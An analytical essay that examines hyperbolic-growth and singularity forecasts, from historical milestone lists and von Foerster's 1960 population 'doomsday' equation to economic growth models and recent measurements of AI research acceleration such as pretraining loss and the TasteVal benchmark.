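Defenders of the series reply that independent calculations agree. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cites Australian, Russian and American calculations that put a global turning point near the middle of the 21st century. Korotayev checked this claim and rejected it. Graeme Snooks, the Australian, had not calculated a date, Kurzweil, the American, had not derived one from his event charts, and Panov, the Russian, had calculated 2004.

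Korotayev's own reply is better. He at first had serious doubts about the milestone lists' dates, descriptions and choice of events, but changed his mind because Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and had no sources in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian works or Russian translations. Few of the ten milestones Modis lists between 400 million and 150,000 years ago match Panov's seven for the same period, yet the two fitted curves are almost identical.

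This answers the objection about shared sources, at least for these two lists. It doesn't answer the objection about memory, because both men compiled their lists within a few years of each other and looked back from almost the same moment. It also doesn't rule out a shared habit of selection, because two different samples of history should give the same curve either if history really is accelerating or if compilers tend to space events evenly on a logarithmic scale.

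The close match between 2027 and 2029 is weaker evidence than it seems. Panov and Korotayev used the same list but got dates 23 years apart because their methods differed. Twenty-three years is negligible compared with a gap of a billion years, so only the last few milestones can determine the date.

Lists of milestones compiled in other centuries would be a better test. If careful compilers in 1500 and 1800 had produced curves that ended soon after their own time, the cause would almost certainly be the way people remember the past. Schmidhuber's historian is invented, but a real one, Henry Adams, described phases of history in 1909 that pointed to an end in 1921. Adams used a different rule, so his case is only suggestive.

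### Has change already peaked?

Even those who accept the milestones disagree about what they show. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same points could be the first half of an S-shaped curve or a run of events that ends in a singularity. Modis chose the S-shaped curve for accumulated complexity. The complexity that each milestone adds then follows a bell-shaped curve:

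complexity added = *Mα* / [(1 + e^(−*α*(*n* − *n*₀))) × (1 + e^(*α*(*n* − *n*₀)))]

Here *n* is the milestone's number, *n*₀ is where the peak falls, *α* sets the curve's steepness and *M* is the final total. In 2002 Modis put the peak at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. He expected the next milestones around 2033 and 2078, with longer and longer gaps after that.

Modis preferred this curve partly because a statistical test gave it a confidence level of 70 percent, against 30 percent for the accelerating one. But 30 percent is far too high to reject a curve, and he himself says the two fit about equally well except at the most recent point.

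Modis also had a theoretical reason. When cream mixes into coffee, the cup is simple to describe at the start and at the end, and most complex in between, while the cream is still swirling. He thinks society's complexity will likewise rise and then fall as disorder increases. He concedes that the mathematical link he uses between complexity and disorder doesn't hold in general. The comparison is also loose because the cup is a closed system, whereas the Earth constantly receives energy from the sun.

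For a while, events seemed to support Modis's forecast. In the paper that grew out of a 2021 talk, he reported that none of the five new milestones that the accelerating curve predicted for 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021 had appeared. He then counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone. It came fourteen years after the accelerating curve's date for the next milestone and ten years before the date he had forecast.

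Modis took this as support for his conclusion, but it is a problem for the 2002 curve. That curve peaks at *Mα*/4, or 0.0266 with his figures, so the shortest gap it allows is 1/0.0266, or about 38 years. The gap between the internet and AI was 28 years. He fitted a new curve to a new list of fourteen milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. The new curve has a higher peak, which falls between the internet and AI, at about 2015 if one interpolates between their dates. The peak has therefore become some 25 years later in about as much time.

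The new curve puts the next milestones around 2050, 2085 and 2142. All of the predicted slowdown is still in the future. On the new list, the gaps between milestones since the industrial revolution are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and none is longer than the one before.

Korotayev accepts the hyperbola as a description of the past but doesn't expect it to end in an explosion. He points out that world population once followed the same kind of curve and left it in the early 1970s, decades before the curve would have reached infinity. He thinks the pace of major change began to slow at about the same time, and reads the dates 2027 and 2029 as signs of a turning point after which change slows over the long term.

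His formula can be checked against the years since 1995. If the curve had continued, four more milestones, each as important as the industrial revolution, would have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts only one in that time, which favors a slowdown over acceleration toward infinity. But counting the smartphone, gene editing, deep learning and chatbots separately could give all four, and the method has no rule to exclude them.

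## What happened to the growth curves that pointed to 2026?

World population offers a fairer test of whether history follows a curve with a final date, because counting people takes less judgment than choosing milestones. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, fitted a formula to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. The formula made the number of people infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date we have now reached.

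### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that a population's growth slows as the population gets larger. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each additional fly leaves less for the rest, and their numbers level off. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot thought people were different. People communicate and form coalitions, they argued, until humanity as a whole is in effect playing a game against nature. A larger coalition plays it better, so a larger population can support further growth.

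They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with the population and let the data determine how steeply. A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent *a* of about 1, which means that a population twice as large grows about twice as fast in percentage terms. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains: 34 years from 1960, then 17, then 8. The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 percent.

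The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the .87 in the fitted date, 2026.87, falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years, so any day between 2021 and 2032 would have been about as good a prediction.

Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population either. When the paper appeared, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he was using the equation to argue for population control. He and his coauthors dismissed the fear of famine because technology had always kept people fed, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the birth rate equal to the death rate.

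The table compares the formula with what happened, in billions of people.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) took the last figure from United Nations data a month before that date. The formula gives a population of 179 billion for a year before the date.

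### When population left the curve

For more than three decades the formula underestimated population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the predicted curve in 1994, halfway to the date. The curve overtook it at about that time, and the gap has grown ever since.

The growth rate departed from the formula before total population did. According to the population table in Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s. The formula required 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 percent. The break came in the 1970s, but the surplus that had built up before then kept the total close to the formula for another twenty years. In 1995 the formula still matched the total to within about 1 percent, although it required growth of 3.1 percent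 a year and the actual rate was half that.

The cause was a fall in births. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 today (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). The 1960 paper had set almost the same target for its peoplo-stat, "just a little above two children" per family on average, and had mentioned taxing larger families as one way to reach it. Some governments restricted births, most severely China's, but fertility also fell in countries that left the choice to parents.

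The curve would have failed soon afterward anyway, because people can't have children fast enough to keep up with it. The fastest natural growth that whole countries have sustained is about 4 percent a year, as in Kenya around 1980, and the formula requires more than that from 2002 onward.

Rocha (2026), who had discussed the "doomsday" paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the prediction's failure was the point. On this reading, von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to a system that can regulate itself. That fits the passage on the peoplo-stat. But von Foerster and his coauthors also expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, so they did trust part of the extrapolation.

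### The same curve with newer data

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted 1/*N* against time, which turns a hyperbola of this kind into a straight line.

He found a straight line only for the last few centuries. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential, on a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130 and given the world about 0.8 billion people today. Around 1700, the population began to grow about four times as fast. From then until 2000, it followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date.

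This removes much of the original argument's appeal. Von Foerster's coalitions were supposed to have worked in the same way for two thousand years, whereas Yakovenko needs a change of regime, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000, but this correlation can't separate the effect of coal from that of new crops or better sanitation.

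*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) instead divides the same history into three hyperbolic periods, the last running from 1400 to 1950, with disturbed intervals between them. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, 2001) puts the singularity at 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and economic output. Population estimates for the distant past are too rough to settle which description is best. The acceleration itself is much more certain. By Kremer's figures, population grew 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the time of Christ, 0.07 percent a year from then to 1600, and 2 percent a year in the 1960s.

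Yakovenko also proposed a replacement for the part of the curve that failed. He rounded off the singularity into a peak:

*N* = 263 billion / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, the 32 makes little difference, so the formula is almost the same as the old hyperbola. It peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030. He expects the curve to bend because the time scale of growth on a hyperbola keeps shrinking. It was 300 years three centuries ago and is now shorter than a human life, and he doubts that population can respond faster than people live and die.

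That explains why the hyperbola had to end, but not why a decline should mirror the rise. The United Nations count is already slightly above his maximum, although he fitted his formula to World Bank figures, which run a little lower. His curve falls from its peak in 2030 to 5.8 billion by 2062. Even if there were no births in those 32 years, deaths at the present rate of about 60 million a year would reduce the population by only about 1.9 billion, less than the fall he predicts. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko says it might come a decade or two after 2030, but argues that this would hardly matter on the scale of human history.

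### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team assumed that larger populations grow faster without working out why. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism made of two older ideas:

1. Technology limits population. When farming improves, more people survive, until income per person falls back to the level at which the population only replaces itself.
2. Population drives technology. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas for everybody.

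In symbols, let *p* be population and *A* the level of technology. Output is *A* · *p*^*α*, where *α* is less than 1 because more people have to share the same land. Income per person is then *A* / *p*^(1−*α*). If that stays constant, each 1 percent improvement in technology supports 1/(1 − *α*) percent more people, or 3 percent if *α* is two-thirds. The second idea makes the growth rate of technology equal to *gp*, where *g* is inventiveness per person. Together they give

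growth rate of population = *gp* / (1 − *α*)

which is von Foerster's equation with an exponent of exactly 1.

Kremer tested this on estimates reaching back a million years. He found that each additional billion people went with 0.524 percentage points more growth per year, and that the line relating the two passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. If that relationship had held from 1960, when there were 3.02 billion people, the population would have become infinite after 1 / (0.00524 × 3.02), or about 63 years, in 2023.

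The ancient population figures are partly guesswork, and Kremer worried that the people who compiled them had let their own theories shape the estimates. He concluded that any such bias would work against his theory, because his main source described long periods of stagnation between great inventions.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, and they had. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania had neither boomerangs nor stone tools with handles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. Kremer calculated that the probability of the four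 regions still inhabited ranking in order of size by chance was 1 in 24.

The ranking fits the model, but it can't isolate the effect of population, because a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The sizes of the gaps fit less well. The model predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometer in the Americas in 1500, but Kremer used an estimate of 0.36.

### Why the loop broke

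In Kremer's simple model, population goes to infinity because the number of people is assumed to adjust instantly to the food supply. Real populations can grow only so fast. As technology improves more quickly, its growth eventually exceeds population growth, and income per person begins to rise. For most of history higher incomes meant more surviving children, but above a certain level they have meant fewer, because higher wages make a parent's time more expensive and families spend more on educating each child.

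The loop therefore breaks its own link between income and population growth. More people produced more ideas and the ideas made people rich, but once people were rich, extra income no longer led them to have more children. Kremer stressed that population growth had fallen below the trend because of prosperity, not because of war, epidemics or tyranny.

However, he published his account in 1993, when the slowdown was already visible, and took the fall in fertility at high incomes from observation. The model shows that hyperbolic population growth can end without a catastrophe, but nobody could have used it in 1960 to predict when that would happen.

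Technological growth afterward depends on whether ideas get harder to find. If they don't, a large, stable population keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If they do, as the economist Charles Jones proposed in work that Kremer discusses, steady progress needs a growing number of researchers, so it fades when the population stops growing.

Countries use one another's inventions, so evidence from individual economies is a poor test of the worldwide loop between people and ideas. Kremer's example was Belgium, which grew rich mostly on ideas from elsewhere. The same limit applies to a 2026 working paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott that seems to contradict the loop. It found that lower birth rates have not reduced economic output, as Straus reports in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*.

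### Did the economy follow the same curve?

World output, like population, stopped following a hyperbola. It grew by nearly 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and has since grown more slowly, at around 3 percent in recent years. Total output is population multiplied by income per person, and incomes did not rise fast enough to keep output on the curve after population left it.

Robin Hanson, the economist who organized the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, doubted that there was a single curve. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits three modes of exponential growth to two million years of estimated world output. The later version of the paper gives doubling times of about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Within each mode, the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred before a mode more than a hundred times faster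 took over.

On this view, steady growth since the middle of the twentieth century is normal, and any further acceleration would come as a jump to a new mode of growth. If the pattern held, the next economy would double in days or weeks. But the pattern consists of only two transitions. Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial economy is also odd, because it implies growth of more than 11 percent a year, which the world economy has never reached. In his fit, industry had not yet fully taken over from farming.

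Hanson's dates varied too. On 5 June 1998, he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that a faster growth mode might arrive within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In another essay that month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he argued instead from the supply of investment and suggested a century and a half.

David Roodman returned to the single curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as noise. Roodman built chance into the growth process itself, so that a plague or a burst of invention affects all later growth. When the model is fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, growth still accelerates, and the median path reaches infinity in 2047. He took this as a sign that the economy's path is unstable rather than as a literal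 forecast.

The slowdown since the 1970s counts against Roodman's curve, as he acknowledged. He replied that earlier slowdowns each ended in a new burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. This is a reasonable warning against treating fifty years as the end of a trend thousands of years long. But none of those slowdowns came from people choosing to have fewer children as they grew richer, so they are weak evidence that this one will end the same way.

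In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus instead looked for signs of an approaching singularity in recent economic statistics. He reasoned that computers could cause runaway growth only if they can readily replace other inputs, above all human labor. If they can, productivity and wages should be growing ever faster, capital should be accumulating faster relative to output, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital.

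Five of Nordhaus's seven tests came out negative. Productivity and wages, for example, were not accelerating. The two positive tests found that capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that extending the trends put a singularity no earlier than about the end of the century. His data mostly predate the AI systems of the 2020s, so they describe the effect of ordinary computers. The tests are still useful because they set out what a change should look like.

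### Can AI restore the loop?

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that AI could repair the broken link. Wealth no longer produces more people, but if machines can do research, wealth can buy more researchers directly. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 equations already contained this loop.

Population growth stopped because rich parents choose smaller families. The idea avoids this problem because a rich company can buy more computers. Copying a trained system also takes far less time than raising and educating a scientist.

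Growth economists have since examined the argument more formally. In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* (2021), Tom Davidson found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labor very effectively. In these models, more capital produces more output, part of which is invested in more capital, and better technology raises the output of all that capital.

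As a rough calculation, suppose the economy adds 10 percent more machines. If output then rises by more than 10 percent, the next round of investment is proportionally larger and growth speeds up. If it rises by less, growth slows down.

| Effect of 10 percent more machines | People still do most work | AI can do all work |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output with the same technology | 4% | 9% |
| Eventual gain from 10 percent more research | at most 3% | 3% |
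| Total | at most 7% | 12% |
| Growth | slows | accelerates |

The 4 percent reflects capital's usual share of income. The 9 percent applies if machines do everything except supply land and natural resources, which account for the remaining tenth. The 3 percent is close to what Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' 2020 estimates for the United States imply, and it already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. So the loop can work even when research has strongly diminishing returns, as long as machines can replace nearly all labor.

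Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts rest on "knife edge conditions". If returns to capital diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase, output grows toward infinity. The table partly answers this objection. In the last column, capital alone has diminishing returns, with 10 percent more capital raising output by 9 percent, but the gain from research lifts the total past the threshold with some room to spare. If tasks that only people can do accounted for another 20 percent of income, though, the total would be 7 + 3 = 10 percent and growth would be only exponential.

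That share might not stay small. When machines make most things cheap, whatever still depends on people becomes relatively expensive and takes up more of spending. The same applies within research. If a tenth of the work on a project has to proceed at human speed, because it involves clinical trials or decisions that people insist on making, even infinitely fast machines can finish the project at most ten times sooner. That would be an enormous gain, but a loop requires continuing gains, and this one would happen only once.

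The owners of the machines also have to keep investing. Hanson argued in a 1998 essay on the supply of investment that people's desire to spend some of their income now limits investment in slow-growing economies. In a fast-growing economy, returns would be so high that the world's total wealth would be the limit instead. Human choices broke the population loop, and they could slow this one too. But high returns would give people a strong reason to keep investing, while richer parents had no comparable reason to have more children.

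Alexander's conclusion therefore follows if machines can replace people across almost the whole economy at a price that output can cover, even if they are no more intelligent than people. Nordhaus's tests suggest looking for this in the share of income that goes to machines and their owners, which would have to rise toward nine-tenths. In the United States, workers still receive more than half.

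## Is change speeding up now?

World population and output stopped following their accelerating curves about fifty years ago. Whether invention itself is speeding up depends on what one measures. By the usual estimates, each researcher now adds less to economic growth than a researcher did a few decades ago. However, new products reach people sooner than they once did. In AI research, several measures show faster progress since 2024, and one shows a dramatic speedup in 2026. The evidence that AI itself is the cause is much weaker.

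### Are ideas getting harder to find?

A technology can improve at a steady rate because each researcher keeps finding as much as before, or because more and more researchers each find less. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb separated the two in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using the identity

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

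Research productivity is the growth each researcher adds. The number of researchers is estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so the estimate reflects spending on equipment as well as salaries.

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity had fallen by about 7 percent a year. In 2014, a workforce the size of 1971's would have needed about 36 years for the next doubling.

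Those 43 years contained 21 to 22 doublings, so each one took only about 14 percent more research than the last. The designers in Yudkowsky's halving series would easily make up for that increase. The chip industry didn't accelerate in the same way because people did the designing. Better computers were helping those designers all along, so the ideas themselves may have become harder by more than 14 percent per doubling.

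Bloom and his coauthors found the same pattern across the American economy. Research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had not risen, and research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per researcher had increased. The link between a firm's patents and its growth had stayed fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patents had declined. If they are right, growth has slowed mostly for reasons other than research. However, a patent is a legal claim, and firms have reasons to file more patents even when they have not discovered more. Neither explanation supports Kurzweil's law, because output doesn't accelerate in either.

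Another measure is whether a discovery replaces earlier work. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) checked whether later papers that cite a work also cite that work's sources. If they don't, the work has probably displaced what came before. Average disruptiveness by this measure fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010. But Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) traced much of the fall to papers whose reference lists are missing from the database. These papers automatically get the highest score, and they are more common among older work. The decline in research productivity is better supported because it is calculated from spending and output.

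Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) reports that output per hour in the United States grew by about 2.8 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, and by about 1.6 percent a year from then until 2014. At those rates, the time it takes output per hour to double rose from about 25 years to about 43. Gordon argues that growth slowed because some improvements can happen only once. Running water, electric light and the car transformed nearly every part of daily life within a few decades. Computers and the internet revived growth in the mid-1990s, but the revival was over by about 2004.

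One objection is that output statistics leave out much of what computers provide, such as free search and video calls. Gordon answers that the statistics left out even more in the earlier period, including most of the value of clean water and lower child mortality. His figures end before the AI systems of the 2020s, so they can't show whether those systems will reverse the decline.

### The complexity brake

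In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed that such slowdowns come from a "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving exponentially, but they thought a singularity would also need much better software, which nobody could write without first understanding how human thinking works. Because the brake slows that understanding, they expected people to still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near.

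Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that they had exaggerated the brain's complexity. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, but much of it repeats, so it compresses to about 50 million. Kurzweil assigned half of that to the brain. He argued that engineers can handle the complexity of a design that fits into 25 million bytes, and that the brain's billions of connections must come from repeating a much smaller number of patterns.

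This is a good argument that the brain's design is finite and compact, but a weak one about how long it will take to understand. A growing embryo carries out most of the steps that turn the genome into a brain, and a short set of instructions can produce something that takes a very long time to analyze.

AI came from neural networks trained on text, not from understanding the brain as both sides had expected, so the brake hardly affected the software they were discussing.

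It may still slow other sciences, but part of it comes from human limits. A biologist needs decades to master one specialty, whereas a single AI model can learn from the literature of all of them. As a sign of how much this could matter, the political scientists Andy Hall and Andy Myers write in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) that AI is now solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip". But biologists, unlike mathematicians, are slowed by experiments as well as reading, because they have to wait for cells to grow.

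### How fast do technologies spread?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. It averaged more than a century for steam and motor ships and less than two decades for personal computers.

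Some of this fall is an artifact of the data, which end in 2003. A technology invented in 1973 can't show a lag of more than thirty years, however slowly it reaches the remaining countries. But the cutoff can't explain the whole fall, because mobile phones did reach nearly every country within a few decades.

ChatGPT spread faster still. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023, within a year of its release, and more than 800 million in October 2025, Tech.eu reported that month. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The number of users doubled about every eight months between late 2023 and October 2025, but at the following year's pace a doubling would take about twenty months. This slowdown fits the usual S-shaped curve of a successful product, which has to flatten because there are only about 8.3 billion people.

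ChatGPT could spread this quickly because its users already had phones, computers and internet connections, whereas a telephone company had to run a wire to each customer. ChatGPT's fast adoption is therefore partly a result of decades of earlier investment, and a technology that needs new buildings or machines would not spread as fast.

People can also adopt a technology long before it has much effect. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, distinguished when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there eventually use it. A country can have a few tractors, for example, while most of its farms still work without them. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them.

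In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the historian Paul David described a similar delay within one country. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but at the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half about two decades later. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The biggest gains came later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

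Early studies of chatbots at work fit this pattern. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots' average effect on earnings and hours was too small to detect, and the data ruled out effects larger than about 1 percent. Today's AI agents can do far more than the chatbots in that study, so the result shows only that chatbots can have hundreds of millions of users and still have a small economic effect.

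### OpenAI's pretraining record

Acceleration would matter most in AI research, because Good's and Vinge's arguments both depend on machines that improve machines. Steady progress there is already fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, and in all three it halves every six to eight months. A feedback loop should shorten that halving time.

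In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published new data on this question in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, or small piece of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On the usual logarithmic scale, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, compared with 47 percent at 0.76.

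METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI had tested 13 models on one fixed sample of its own code. METR fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

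The old rate is a poor baseline for 2026, however, because it largely reflects a long stall in pretraining. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, as much as the first line falls in three and a half years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining then hardly improved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

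The end of a stall at OpenAI could explain the jump without any help from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. gw treats this as the default explanation without claiming it is certain. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is used up, whereas a feedback loop should keep it steep or make it steeper. There is less than a year of data so far, which is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

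The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges that it used little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

Even a perfect measure of loss would cover only part of AI progress. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it skills such as solving problems step by step. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published the corresponding loss curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and stressed that loss doesn't depend on this second stage. Ben Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

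In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure the progress that loss doesn't capture, using models anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, roughly half of recent progress does not show up in a loss curve.

Broader measures of capability do show acceleration, but it came earlier and was milder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. The fourth, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change in pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at individual companies on Epoch's main index and found that the rate of improvement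 roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025.

People have credited the second change to AI agents that help write AI software, but nobody had suggested this for the first change, when agents were still too weak. The blogger asks whether both companies instead got the same one-time gain from training models to reason, and Anthropic got it later. Growth that speeds up once and then keeps its new rate does not lead to a final date.

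The broad indexes don't show the sharp break of 2026 either, so for now the most dramatic curve in AI has the least support from other measures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could explain why the loss data break from their trend while two capability indexes don't. They offered this only as a hypothesis.

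### Is AI shortening its own cycle of improvement?

None of these curves shows who did the research. Experiments can give a better indication by comparing people who have different amounts of AI help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours of active working time to try to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its later model Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

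That is a large gain between two models, but it applies only to the hours people spend working. If half of a project's time is human work and the other half is waiting for training runs, making the human work 1.8 times as fast speeds up the whole project by less than 30 percent.

Counts of code exaggerate the effect for a similar reason. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that a researcher accomplishes somewhat more than twice as much as before.

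Choosing which experiment to run is another part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark meant to isolate it, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for pretraining. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes all the code. Each run is limited to 40 hours on one advanced chip.

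They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same conditions. They used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard, then calculated how much computing time each model saved. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. They tested 20 models released since 2023, usually with six runs on each problem. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

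The trend depends heavily on which result one follows.

| Measure in TasteVal | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time saved | 14 months | 3 months |
| Quality of the final result | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

Both rows can be right. Suppose an expert's score reaches 98 after 20 hours and then rises to 100 by hour 40. A model that scores 2 percent higher than the expert at every moment reaches about 100 after 20 hours, so it gets a multiplier of 2. But doubling the computing time in this example adds only two points. The multiplier can therefore grow rapidly while the research results improve slowly.

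A self-improving AI has to find methods better than any existing ones, so the quality of the final result matters at least as much as the time saved. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed their tasks to give quick, clear feedback, which much real research lacks. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can now match or beat experts at one part of the research cycle. The three-month doubling time is based on less than a year of data and may not last.

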